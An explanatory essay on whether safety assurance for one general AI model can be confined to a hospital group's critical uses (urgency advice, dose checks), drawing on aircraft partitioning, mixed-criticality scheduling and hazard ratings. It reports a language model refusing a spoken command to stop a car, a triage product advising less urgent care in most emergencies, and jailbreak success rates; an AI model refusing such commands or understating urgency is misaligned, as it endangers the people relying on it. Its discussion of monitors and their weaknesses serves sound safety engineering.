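# One general AI model for both trivial and safety-critical tasks: can assurance be separated?

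## What it means for one model to serve both trivial and safety-critical tasks

A general model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data and offers for many uses. It is also called a foundation model or a general-purpose AI model, terms that *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats as equivalent. People ask the same model what to give a nephew for his birthday and whether chest pain calls for an ambulance. Safety engineers call a task safety-critical when a wrong, late or missing output can injure people or do comparable harm, and they want strict evidence before they let a machine perform it. Can that evidence be required only for the dangerous uses, or does the whole model have to meet the strictest standard because some of its uses do?

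Aircraft makers have long faced a similar problem, because an airliner carries both flight controls and passenger entertainment. They isolate the two so that a fault in the entertainment system cannot affect the controls, and aviation standards require them to demonstrate this isolation before they can apply less strict assurance to the entertainment system. A general AI model has no obvious place for such a separation, because every request uses the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

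### Why one model does so many jobs

A provider is an organisation that trains a general model and offers it to others, and a deployer is an organisation that puts the model to a particular use. Few deployers could train their own model. Large language models take great resources to produce, as Feakins, Habli and colleagues note in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), an appraisal of such models in cars, and deployers usually build an off-the-shelf one into their system. A deployer could buy a separate, specialised model for each dangerous task, but would then have to integrate and monitor all of them, and might get worse answers.

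Whether the answers would be worse is disputed, at least in medicine. In June 2026 Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published a comparison of three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two specialised medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better on 500 questions from two standard benchmarks and on 100 questions based on real physicians' queries, for which physicians ranked the answers without knowing which system had produced them. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports the dispute that followed. The maker of OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, partly because the general models' training data had probably included the benchmark questions. A later study favoured OpenEvidence, but the company had helped to collect the data and had paid the physicians who judged the answers. The physicians' rankings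 are the best evidence in the first study, though the physicians may have favoured fluent writing as well as sound medicine.

In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, too, most medical models failed to beat several general ones. The models also differed in size and generation, so the result does not show that medical training is useless. But a hospital buys a whole product rather than a training method, so this comparison is close to the one it needs. Specialist models can be cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, did well for its size at one five-hundredth of the computing cost of the most expensive competitor.

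According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), the prevailing practice is to expect a single model to fill many roles. The healthcare products that OpenAI (2026) launched in January all run on its GPT-5.2 models, and hospital staff use them to look up medical evidence, consult their institution's policies and draft discharge summaries. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a European university hospital that put one general model, Qwen3-235B, on its own servers; 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. Stanford's medical centre instead gives staff access to 18 models and tries to match each fixed task with the most suitable one, according to Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*.

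### A hospital group with four uses

Suppose that a hospital group buys access to one general model and puts it to four uses:

- (a) answering visitors' questions about parking, visiting hours and the café;
- (b) drafting letters and contracts for the administration;
- (c) advising patients, who describe their symptoms in an app, how urgently to seek care;
- (d) checking drug doses before a nurse gives them.

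The group is invented, but hospitals already do much of this. Staff at one health system had used a chatbot about 350,000 times, by far most often to polish text, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Atlantic Health (2026), a hospital group in New Jersey, launched a chatbot in August that helps patients find the right level of care. Hughes reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (2026) that a cancer centre in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its sites. The agent works on the line that patients call to reach triage nurses, who judge how urgent a case is. A pilot cut the share of calls going straight to a nurse by nearly two-thirds.

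Many people ask a chatbot the same questions without going through a hospital. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about health, and that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about it every day.

### How a request travels

One evening a patient writes in the hospital group's app that her chest has felt tight since dinner, adding that it is probably nothing. Her message passes through several stages before it affects her care, and the model is only one of them.

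A request begins in a product, such as an app, website or record system, which determines who can ask, what information accompanies the question and where the answer goes. The product places a system prompt before the user's message, containing standing instructions that the deployer has written for this use. The prompt for urgency advice might list the symptoms that always call for an ambulance, while the one for visitors might rule out medical topics. The model usually follows the system prompt, but the prompt is only text and nothing compels the model to obey it. Feakins and colleagues repeat other researchers' comparison with a fox guarding the henhouse. They add that such instructions have had some early success elsewhere, but count as untested for safety-critical work until someone tests them in the setting concerned.

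The product then adds the earlier part of the conversation and any relevant documents. Vanderbilt Health, an American health system, has an assistant that helps patients write clearer messages to their care teams. It pairs each patient's question with Vanderbilt's own triage protocols and national nursing guidelines, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. At Stanford, the software that Shah and colleagues built selects parts of the patient's record by date and type of visit. It chooses a model based on the length of the text and splits the text if it is too long for the model to process at once.

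Input filters, programs that can block or alter a request, may screen all this first. The model's weights are then applied to one long text that contains the hospital's instructions, the protocol and the patient's own words, one after another. The model computes a reply from this text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. Answering does not change the weights, so the parking question that a visitor asked a minute earlier did not alter them. The computation may run on servers in the hospital, as in the case that Yuksel describes, or on those of a cloud company. Vanderbilt Health, for example, uses a model from OpenAI through Microsoft's Azure service.

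Output filters can block or change the reply before a person or another program acts on it. At Vanderbilt Health the assistant gives no medical advice, and the patient can edit its draft or send her original wording. In Talk2Drive, an open-source system that Feakins and colleagues tested, software turns the model's output into a command that moves a car. The hospital group's uses lie between these two. A nurse sees the dose check's result with the patient's chart at hand, while the patient with the tight chest may be alone, and may go to bed if the app tells her the symptom can wait until morning.

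The group can give each use its own app, system prompt, documents and staff. All four uses still share the same weights, and they also share the servers and the provider's filters unless the group arranges otherwise.

### Criticality, assurance, interference and common-cause failure

Criticality is the level of assurance against failure that a task needs, and it depends on the harm a failure could do. It is a property of the task, not the model. The same model can give a café's opening hours and judge whether a drug dose is safe, but only a mistake about the dose is likely to kill someone. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important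 protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, lets the effort follow the risk. Somebody who generates a picture in place of clip art can use an ordinary chatbot with no formal process. Somebody who summarises the results of medical investigations has to foresee likely failures and build a wider system around the tool to catch them. Direct control of a treatment could be extremely dangerous in Alexander's view, because the technology comes with almost none of the guarantees on which safety-critical software relies. (Laws such as the EU's AI Act draw their own lines between uses.)

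Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) points out that AI researchers use "safety" to cover a wide range of harms, whereas engineers of critical systems use it for the harm that a system may do to its surroundings. The engineers' sense is the relevant one for the hospital group.

A model can perform well in general and still lack assurance for a particular use. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product for consumers. The researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties and presented each under 16 conditions, such as someone playing down the symptoms, for a total of 960 interactions. The product handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well. But in more than half of the cases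 that physicians judged to be emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. In one asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. The test covered one version of the product in early 2026, without any hospital's own protocols, so the figure does not apply to the hospital group's app, and the group would need figures of its own.

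Interference is any way in which one use of a shared component can change the behaviour of another. If thousands of visitors ask during a snowstorm whether the clinics are open, the dose check may have to wait in a queue on the same servers, and a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one. Interference can also come through the weights. If the provider retrains the model because business customers want friendlier letters, the advice to the patient with the tight chest might become more soothing too. Shah and colleagues guard against such changes by rerunning the tests for each automated task whenever a provider updates or retires the model behind it. Engineers call two functions independent when they have shown that interference between them is absent or under control.

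A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats several components meant to back each other up. Such a fault can affect two uses of a model even if nothing passes between them. For example, the hospital's model might draft a discharge letter that includes a drug dose, and then be used to check that dose. If the model has learnt the wrong maximum dose for that drug, the draft and the check will both be wrong, and they will agree. Using a different model for the check may help less than hoped. McDermid and colleagues expect two models that learnt from the same data to have similar limitations, and they have the same worry about using one underlying model both for the task and, after some adaptation, as the safeguard.

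### Upstream and downstream safety

Work on the safety of general models has developed largely separately from the engineering that produced these terms. McDermid and colleagues call the work on general models "upstream" and the engineering "downstream".

Upstream safety concerns the model in general, however it is later used. Providers test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyber-attack, and have experts attack it to find weaknesses. If the results are bad, they retrain the model or add safeguards such as input filters. Downstream safety concerns a system in its context of use. The analyst starts from a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. The analyst then works back to the faults that could cause it and looks for ways to control them. For use (c), one hazard is that a patient with a heart attack stays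 at home. This could happen because of a fault in the model's weights, if the model takes her "probably nothing" at face value. It could also happen because of faults outside the weights, if the product retrieves the wrong protocol or the servers fail and the app shows no answer.

The two kinds of work also differ in what counts as a good result. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers of critical systems may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations, or fewer. Evaluations of general models have reported that tens of percent of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards) succeed. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use, which upstream tests largely leave out. Car engineers sometimes analyse a component before they know where it will go, but one of the three authors found this hard even for an electric motor, because the analysis has to cover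 every arrangement, such as one motor on the axle or one at each wheel. A general model has far more possible uses, and Shah and colleagues concluded that no set of benchmarks can anticipate all of them.

Downstream analysts need to know how a component fails, but the provider of a general model holds much of that knowledge. Feakins and colleagues describe a dual challenge, in which the deployer has to assure the model in a particular setting and had no control over its data or training. They gave 30 spoken driving commands to each of four language models. One model refused a command to stop the car, which is a hazard on the road. The researchers trace such refusals to upstream work on the model's values. Some models also took many seconds to answer, which is too long for steering. The experiment was meant to show that these failures occur, not how often. McDermid and colleagues suggest,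 as a subject for research, that upstream testing could produce a list of the typical ways general models go wrong, which downstream analysts would work through for each use.

The hospital group needs to work out which evidence it can confine to urgency advice and dose checks, and which must cover the shared model whatever anybody asks it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) leans towards confinement, arguing that full verification of a general model is a remote prospect and, for many open-ended tasks, hard even to specify. It recommends that such models work inside explicit boundaries while other parts of the system determine how much authority they get. But it also warns that a failure at any one boundary can invalidate guarantees made elsewhere. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, add that general models can be more complex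 than established, context-specific assurance methods were built to handle.

Even simple evidence is hard to assign to a single use. If the group's pharmacists put a thousand dose questions to the model and check every answer, the results are evidence about use (d), but also about one particular set of weights, which the provider may replace next month to improve the model's letters.

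## What embedded-systems engineering requires before assurance can be separated

In aircraft, cars and industrial plant, engineers by default treat all the software on a shared computer as strictly as its most dangerous function requires. They can treat the other functions less strictly only if they can show that those functions cannot make the dangerous one fail. An airliner's entertainment system gets lighter treatment under this exception.

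### The highest level applies unless engineers show independence

Safety standards sort functions into integrity levels by how critical they are. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. ISO 26262, its adaptation for cars, has levels ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, has levels from E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety, to A, for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft. A stricter level requires developers to do more reviewing, testing and analysis, which costs more, but the level does not give a failure rate for the software. *How realistic is the mixed-criticality real-time system model?* (Esper, Nelissen and colleagues, 2015) notes that DO-178C offers no guidance on predicting software reliability because its writers had no confidence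 in the available methods.

Two clauses of IEC 61508-3, the part of the standard on software, set the default. Under clause 7.4.2.8, if software performs both safety functions and other functions, all of it counts as safety-related unless the design ensures that failures of the other functions cannot adversely affect the safety functions. Under clause 7.4.2.9, if software performs safety functions with different SILs, all of it takes the highest SIL among them unless the designers show adequate independence. They can demonstrate either that the functions are independent in both space and time or that any violation of independence is controlled, and they must document their justification.

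Independence in space means that one program cannot change the data another program uses. Independence in time means that one program cannot make another late, for example by using too much processor time or by locking a resource that both need.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, such as stopping a train, not to software alone. Engineers who speak of "SIL 3 software" mean software they trust enough to use in a SIL 3 function. Esper and colleagues add that a program serving several functions must meet the rules for the highest level among them. The hospital group's model has four uses, so by this reasoning its weights would need assurance to the level of the dose check or the urgency advice, whichever is higher, even if nine questions in ten were about parking.

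Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, explains why sharing has this effect. Aircraft makers traditionally ran each function, such as the autopilot or the displays, on its own computer, so a fault mostly stayed where it arose. One shared computer saves weight, power and maintenance, but a faulty program on it can monopolise the processor or overwrite another program's memory. By Rushby's account, the Phobos 1 spacecraft was lost when a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. Certifiers demand assurance in proportion to the consequences of failure, so if a fault in a minor program can reach a critical one, the minor program needs more than light checking.

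Rushby recommends separating functions even when they have the same assurance level, because sharing creates new paths for unintended effects. It is much harder to gain assurance that a program has no such effects than that it does its job.

DO-178C has the same default in other words: components without demonstrated independence count as one component, which takes the level of the worst failure any of them can contribute to. Its main way out is partitioning. A partition is a portion of memory, processor time or another resource that engineers reserve for one function and protect from the rest. Esper and colleagues list five requirements:

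1. Software in one partition must not contaminate another partition's code, stored data, or input and output.
2. It may use the shared processor only during its scheduled time.
3. A hardware failure in one partition must not make software in another partition fail.
4. Software that provides the partitioning must have at least the level of the most critical software in any partition.
5. Engineers must assess hardware that provides the partitioning, to make sure that its failure would not compromise safety.

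The automotive term is freedom from interference. *How to Build a Mixed-Criticality System in Industry?* (Jiang, 2019) quotes the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, which requires developers to develop the elements to the highest ASIL concerned if they cannot argue for this freedom in the preliminary architecture. An annex to the standard lists timing faults to look for, including one program blocking another, two programs waiting for each other forever, and processor time going to the wrong program. The suggested countermeasures include fixed schedules and monitors that check how long a program runs and how often it requests processor time.

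Engineers can sometimes show that parts of a system are independent without a physical barrier between them. *Mixed Criticality Systems* (Burns and Davis, 2022), a review of the field, describes a landing-guidance system for ship-borne helicopters in which code at SIL 4, SIL 3 and SIL 2 of a British defence standard shared a processor and memory space. The developers used formal analysis of information flow to prove that the parts stayed separate. They could do this because they had source code, in which an analyst can trace where each value comes from and where it goes.

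### How partitions work

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) starts from an easily trusted arrangement in which each component of a system has its own computer in a separate box, and wires connect only the components that need to communicate. A separation kernel is a small program that recreates this arrangement on one computer, with no difference that a component could detect. The kernel can be designed without knowing what the components are for.

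Rushby describes a working example, a kernel built at a British defence laboratory for the PDP-11/34 minicomputer. The kernel gave each component a fixed region of memory and its own devices, and used the machine's memory-protection hardware to keep components out of each other's regions. The designers banned direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without passing through that hardware. The kernel occupied only about 5,000 words of memory, including its data.

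Proving that such a kernel works is awkward because some communication between components is legitimate. Rushby's solution is to cut the permitted channels and prove that no others remain. Suppose component A writes to a shared object X and component B reads from it. The analyst replaces X with two separate objects, one for A and one for B. If A and B are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

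The proof of isolation needs six conditions, two of which are central. Take two components, red and black, and let RED(s) and BLACK(s) stand for everything each can observe when the whole machine is in state s. Suppose an operation on behalf of red moves the machine from state s to state t. Then RED(t) must be exactly the state that a private red machine would have reached from RED(s), and BLACK(t) must equal BLACK(s), which means the operation changes nothing that black can observe. The other four conditions extend this to input, output and the choice of the next operation.

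The kernel did not separate the components in time. Each one ran until it yielded the processor, and Rushby treated a component that never did as a reliability problem, not a security problem. Aircraft systems have to solve that problem, so ARINC 653, a 1996 specification for aircraft operating systems, gives each application its own memory and fixed time windows in a repeating cycle. When a window ends, the operating system hands the processor to the next application, even if the last one has not finished. Within its window, an application can schedule its tasks by priority. Applications can exchange messages only through channels that the system's builders fixed in advance.

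Messages can carry errors across even a sound partition. Under IEC 61508, a more critical application should therefore be able to check any data it receives from a less critical one. In the hospital group, a dose check that reads a discharge letter receives such data, because the letter comes from a use with weaker assurance.

In the 1999 report, Rushby proposes the standard that software in one partition must not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. If a partition meets this standard, developers can test their program in it with all the other partitions empty, and the results will still hold when other people's programs fill them. Developers can therefore collect evidence for one function at a time. Rushby acknowledges that the standard needs some qualification for functions that exchange data. It also does not protect against a failure of the shared processor itself,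 so engineers run copies of a function on several processors.

Separate evidence also does not guarantee separate approval. In 2001, authorities certified each aircraft as a whole, and *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) found no established basis for certifying software components independently of their use in a particular aircraft.

### Why the barrier takes the highest level

If a separation kernel fails, every partition may fail with it. Engineers therefore develop the kernel to the highest assurance level of anything it protects, under both IEC 61508 and DO-178C. This is worthwhile only if the kernel is small, because intensive work on a few thousand lines of code then reduces the work needed on the much larger programs that run above it.

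The same logic applies to hardware. Rushby worried that a random bit flip in a large memory-protection unit could systematically send one partition's data into another's memory, and preferred simple units that check addresses against fixed values. Chip makers usually design memory-protection units for speed and flexibility, which makes them harder to assure.

A monitor is a component that watches another and triggers a safe response when it fails. In an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, a monitor might stop the motor if the flow rises above a limit. The program that controls the flow can then have a lower integrity level, because its worst error now leads to a stopped pump and an alarm, and no longer to an overdose. But if the monitor fails there is usually nothing behind it, so the monitor inherits the level that the control program would have had. (Similar reasoning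 applies to a simple backup controller that takes over from a complicated one.)

DO-178C adds two requirements. The monitor must detect the faults it is meant to catch under all necessary conditions, which requires analyzing those faults beforehand. The fault that disables the function it monitors must not also disable the monitor. For instance, a monitor that checks whether a program is late must not wait for the same locked resource as that program.

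These conditions matter to a hospital group that hopes to collect less evidence for its dose check because a filter screens the answers. The filter would then need the evidence that the group no longer collects for the dose check. If the filter worked by asking the same model a second question, the second answer could be wrong for the same reason as the first.

### Planning with two estimates for one task

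Fixed windows waste processor time, because engineers have to size each window for the longest run they consider possible. Suppose an infusion pump's only processor must perform two tasks every 100 milliseconds (ms). The critical task controls the flow of the drug. It never took more than 30 ms in tests, but a pessimistic analysis of its code gives an upper bound of 60 ms. The other task redraws the screen and needs 50 ms. Planning for the bound requires 60 + 50 = 110 ms, which does not fit, so the manufacturer has to buy a faster processor or a second one. Planning for the longest measured time requires only 80 ms, but then the patient's safety depends on the tests having found the slowest case.

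Vestal (2007), in *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, proposed letting a task have several estimates of its worst-case execution time, one for each level of assurance. Vestal, who worked at the avionics maker Honeywell, conjectured that the more confidence engineers need in a time bound, the larger the bound will be. To check whether a task meets its deadline, the engineer uses the estimates at that task's level of assurance, both for the task itself and for every task that may run before it.

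Vestal's formula gives the worst-case response time R of task i, the longest it can take from the start of its period to completion:

R_i = Σ ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ · C_j(L_i)

The sum runs over task i and all tasks with higher priority. T_j is the period of task j, and C_j(L_i) is the time task j may take, estimated at the level of task i. The brackets round up, giving the number of times task j can start before task i finishes. Because R appears on both sides, the engineer starts with a small value of R and recalculates until R stops changing or passes the deadline.

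If the flow task runs first, its response time at the strict level is 60 ms. The screen task needs only the weaker level, so its response time is 50 + 30 = 80 ms. Both are below 100 ms, so one processor is enough. If the screen task ran first, the flow task would finish after 50 + 60 = 110 ms and fail the test.

Burns, Davis and Sanjoy Baruah developed adaptive mixed criticality from Vestal's model in 2011. Under this scheme, if the flow task is still running after 30 ms, the system drops the screen task. The screen freezes, and the flow task finishes by 60 ms. In this example, the flow task would be safe even if the screen task stayed, because the flow task runs first. Dropping the screen task only prevents a backlog of work that is already too late.

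Dropping tasks matters more when the less critical task cannot wait. Suppose the screen task is replaced by one that reads the pump's buttons and needs 12 ms in every 25 ms. This task has to go first, because waiting 30 ms for the flow task would make it miss its deadline. In every 100 ms, the button task needs 48 ms and the flow task may need 60 ms, so the total of 108 ms again does not fit. With adaptive mixed criticality, the flow task still finishes in time. It uses up its first 30 ms by 66 ms at the latest, after the button task has run three times. The system then drops the button task, and the flow task completes its remaining 30 ms by 96 ms.

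Vestal tried the approach on workload data from three avionics systems. The developers' time budgets exceeded the longest measured times by an average of 21.4%, 71.5% and 33.9%. Under the new analysis, the tasks could grow by 11%, 42% and 59% more than under the traditional method before any missed a deadline, though in two of the systems Vestal also cut critical tasks into shorter slices. Vestal calls the results suggestive rather than conclusive, because the data was not collected for this purpose and some of the estimates had to be constructed.

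Burns and Davis report that researchers have since applied the idea to components that learn from data. Each component is guaranteed to contribute a small amount and typically contributes more. The system must reach its safe threshold on the guaranteed contributions alone, and the typical ones only make it faster.

### The objection from industry

By the 2022 review, researchers had published hundreds of papers based on Vestal's model, but engineers who work with the safety standards have been less impressed. Graydon and Bate complained in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2013) that researchers used "criticality" for several different things, and Esper and colleagues developed the complaint in 2015. The standards use criticality to set how carefully developers must build a function, whereas in adaptive scheduling it determines which function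 the computer gives up when time runs short.

The two can conflict because of how the car standard sets its levels. An ASIL depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how well the driver or others could prevent the harm. Two failures that are equally deadly and equally hard to control can be rated ASIL A and ASIL D because the situation that makes the second dangerous is far more common. Jiang gives a case in which stopping an ASIL A function would be much more dangerous than stopping an ASIL B function, whose failure is more likely to cause harm but causes less of it. Engineers may also build a highly critical function from two different components with lower levels, so that one backs up the other. A scheduler that drops everything at the lower level would remove that protection just when the system is under strain.

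Esper and colleagues also argue that researchers neglect isolation. In schemes based on Vestal's model, the timing of a critical task depends on scheduling decisions about less critical ones. Esper and colleagues see a high risk that a certification authority would find this separation insufficient, and recommend suspending only tasks that have no safety role. Ernst and Di Natale (2016), in *Mixed Criticality Systems – A History of Misconceptions?*, similarly find that industry and much of the research community pursue different objectives. In Jiang's summary, they argue that killing a task at any level of criticality could lead to catastrophe.

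Bletsas, Awan and colleagues, including Burns, answered for the researchers in *Decoupling Criticality and Importance in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2018). They accept that criticality and importance differ, and give each task a separate value for each. Criticality determines how pessimistic the time estimate must be, and importance determines whether the system keeps the task during an overload. This requires almost no change to the existing mathematics. Their model also lets the system start new tasks after an overload to make up for those it dropped.

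Critics also objected that no standard provides for several worst-case execution times for one task. Bletsas and colleagues reply that the smaller estimates are thresholds at which the system changes mode, and that a designer can still use a provably safe estimate throughout.

This settles the confusion between criticality and importance, but the answer on isolation is weaker. Bletsas and colleagues list techniques for keeping tasks apart, but leave for further study what happens when a task is requested more often than planned. Burns and Davis themselves wrote in 2022 that the two lines of work do not fit together easily, because flexible scheduling needs partitions that can change while the system runs, whereas certified systems need complete separation or at least fixed partitions.

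The distinction matters outside scheduling too. The hospital group might plan to drop visitors' questions first when its servers are overloaded, since a wrong café opening time hurts nobody. It could then drop a question from a visitor asking which entrance leads to the emergency department.

### Multicore chips reopened the problem

A chip with one core, or processing unit, runs only one program at a time, so each program has the whole machine during its fixed time window. A multicore chip runs several programs at once, and its cores usually share a cache (a small, fast memory for recently used data), the connection to main memory, and the memory controller.

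Suppose the pump's manufacturer moves the flow task and the screen task to separate cores, each with its own region of memory. The screen task loads a large image, which pushes the flow task's data out of the shared cache. The flow task has to fetch its data again from main memory, and its requests queue behind those of the screen task. It runs more slowly, even though nothing has overwritten its data or taken its turn on the processor. It may exceed the 60 ms bound if the analysts calculated that bound with the other core idle.

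Stopping the screen task might not end the interference at once. Jiang points out that requests a task has already sent to a device can stay in hardware buffers and keep blocking more critical requests after the system drops the task.

In a 2016 position paper, CAST-32A, a group of certification authorities from the Americas, Europe and Asia said that developers should identify the channels through which programs on a multicore chip could interfere with each other, mitigate the effects of each channel and verify that the mitigation works. Bletsas and colleagues observe that the authorities do not require zero interference. The European Union's aviation authority turned this guidance into a formal document, AMC 20-193, in January 2022.

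Developers can reserve part of the cache for a critical task or limit how much memory traffic each core may cause. Such measures take effort, can reduce performance and have to suit the particular chip, so many companies stay with the default. Jiang found in 2019 that the three largest suppliers of automotive chips designed their safety products to meet the highest level as a whole rather than to support a mixture of levels.

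### Four questions for a shared component

Engineers had a sound argument for separation on single-core chips, but it failed when the hardware came to share something the argument did not cover. Anyone arguing for separation therefore has to start by listing everything the uses have in common, then explain for each item how a fault could cross from one use to another, what stops it, and who assures the thing that stops it.

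| What do the uses share? | How can a fault cross? | What stops it? | Who assures the thing that stops it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One program overwrites another's data | Memory-protection hardware under a separation kernel | The kernel's developers, to the highest level in any partition |
| Processor time | One program runs too long | A fixed window that ends on time | The operating system's developers, to the same level |
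| Cache and memory connection | One core slows another | Reserved cache and limits on memory traffic | The system's developers, who verify the measures on the actual chip |
| A general model's weights | Training for one use changes answers in another | No known barrier within the weights with a comparable guarantee | Nobody, as long as there is no such barrier |

Memory is easy to divide because each address holds one thing, engineers decide in advance which program may use it, and hardware can then check every access. The weights of a neural network have no such assignment. Training adjusts them to improve the answers overall, and the same weights can help write a letter and check a dose. Researchers can sometimes identify what a part of a network mainly does after training, but this does not prevent the next round of training from changing that part to improve another use.

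An engineer can apply Rushby's test with empty partitions to an aircraft's computer by removing the entertainment software and confirming that the flight software behaves exactly as before. General models have no equivalent test either, because nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to write letters and leave its judgement of drug doses exactly as it was.

Some researchers try to build the divisions in during training. Gradient routing lets chosen training examples change only chosen parts of the network, so that developers can control where a skill is learned and later remove it. Other developers train modules on separate data and combine them afterwards. Many large models already contain "experts", groups of weights of which only a few are used for each piece of text. But training usually determines what each expert learns, and all the experts depend on other layers that every request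 uses. Tests can show that such a method reduces the effect of one skill on another, but not that the effect is absent for every possible input, which is what a proof of separation shows for a kernel.

Even a perfect division between skills would not prevent common-cause failures, such as a wrong maximum dose that both the discharge letter and the dose check rely on. The skills share weights as partitioned programs share a processor, and partitions were never meant to contain a processor failure. The only other option IEC 61508-3 allows is to control violations of independence. For the hospital group, that means placing controls outside the weights and assuring them to the level required for the use they protect.

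## Sorting the uses by the harm a wrong answer can do

Before the hospital group designs controls, it has to give each use of the model an integrity level. Safety engineers assign these levels through hazard analysis, in which they examine what people do with a system's output. They don't need to know anything about the model's weights to do this.

Mistakes at this stage can cause serious harm. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that software-related accidents of modern aircraft have come from faulty safety requirements, and none from a failure to check the software against them. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby leave this analysis to the organisations that build applications on a general model, which here means the hospital group.

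### From a list of functions to a level

The analysis has five steps:

1. List the functions, described by what each does for somebody. "Visitors' chatbot" is too coarse, because the chatbot gives opening times, directions and advice on what to bring for an overnight stay.
2. Ask how each function can fail. An answer can be wrong, missing, late or misleadingly confident.
3. Trace each failure to its effect: who acts on the answer, what they do, and who gets hurt.
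4. Rate how severe the harm is, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how likely it is that someone catches the error in time.
5. Assign a level to each failure. The function takes the highest level among them.

For the dose check, a wrong answer might approve a dose ten times too high. A late answer might arrive after the injection. If the answer is missing, the nurse could take the empty box to mean that the check found no problem. A misleadingly confident answer might be "safe" when the model was never given the patient's kidney function. If the answer had mentioned the gap, the nurse would have looked up the missing information.

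### Three factors from the car standard

ISO 26262, the car standard, offers a pattern for the last two steps. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries or ones the victim may not survive. Exposure runs from E0, a situation so unusual that engineers may disregard it, to E4, one that arises on almost every drive. Controllability is C0 if anyone can avoid the harm, C1 if at least 99% of drivers can, C2 if at least 90% can, and C3 if fewer can.

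A table in the standard assigns a level to each combination. If none of the factors is zero, the level depends only on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM). An airbag that fires without cause on a motorway scores S3, E4 and C3, which adds up to 10, or ASIL D.

The factors do not include the probability that the component fails. The level determines how much work goes into making failures rare, so lowering it because engineers expect few failures would be circular reasoning. For the same reason, neither a high benchmark score nor the errors researchers found in ChatGPT Health change the level of the hospital's urgency advice.

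The scheme needs two changes for the hospital group. First, the person who might catch the error is now whoever receives the answer. Second, exposure has to cover the whole service, because one app answers thousands of people while a car has one driver at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

The table below applies the adapted scheme. The ratings are illustrative, and the group's own clinicians might dispute any of them.

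| Use | Failure | Severity | Exposure | Chance of catching the error | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Visitors' questions | Sends someone with an emergency to a closed entrance | S3: treatment may start too late | E2: a few times a year | C1: signs and staff redirect them | 6: QM |
| (b) Letters | Leaves out the instruction to stop a blood thinner before surgery | S2: serious bleeding, survival likely | E4: every day | C1: a nurse asks again on admission | 7: A |
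| (b) Contracts | Gives the wrong notice period | S0: no injury | Not needed | Not needed | None |
| (c) Urgency advice | Tells a patient with a heart attack to wait until morning | S3: possible death | E4: every day | C3: the patient may be alone and cannot judge | 10: D |
| (d) Dose check | Approves a dose ten times too high | S3: possible death | E3: about once a month | C2: the nurse has training and the chart | 8: B |

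The urgency advice gets a higher level than the dose check, mainly because nobody with medical training sees the advice. Without independence between the uses, the shared weights would therefore need level D.

The dose check's rating depends on the nurse. If nurses come to trust the check and stop reading the chart, C2 becomes C3 and the level rises from B to C. A group that claims the lower level therefore needs evidence that nurses catch the check's wrong answers. Meeting a higher level also takes more than additional testing. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that critical systems need different development methods, not just more effort with everyday ones.

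### The same words from different people

People do not use a product only for its intended purpose. For example, someone might ask the visitors' chatbot, "How many tablets can I take?"

The harm from a wrong answer about a painkiller dose depends partly on who is asking and for whom. A healthy adult with a headache can check the answer against the label on the paracetamol packet. A father may be asking for his feverish two-year-old, whom an adult dose could poison. A woman who takes a blood thinner could bleed dangerously if she adds aspirin. Someone who wrote ten minutes earlier that she cannot go on needs a human being at once and should not be told a dose at all. A nurse might paste the same question from a patient's message into the staff system, where she can check the answer against the patient's chart.

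The sentence does not include the drug, the person's age or the reason for asking, so the group cannot give it a level without considering who is asking and in what setting. The staff system's user is a nurse, but anyone could be typing into the visitors' chatbot, so the cautious choice there is to rate the sentence for the most vulnerable person likely to ask.

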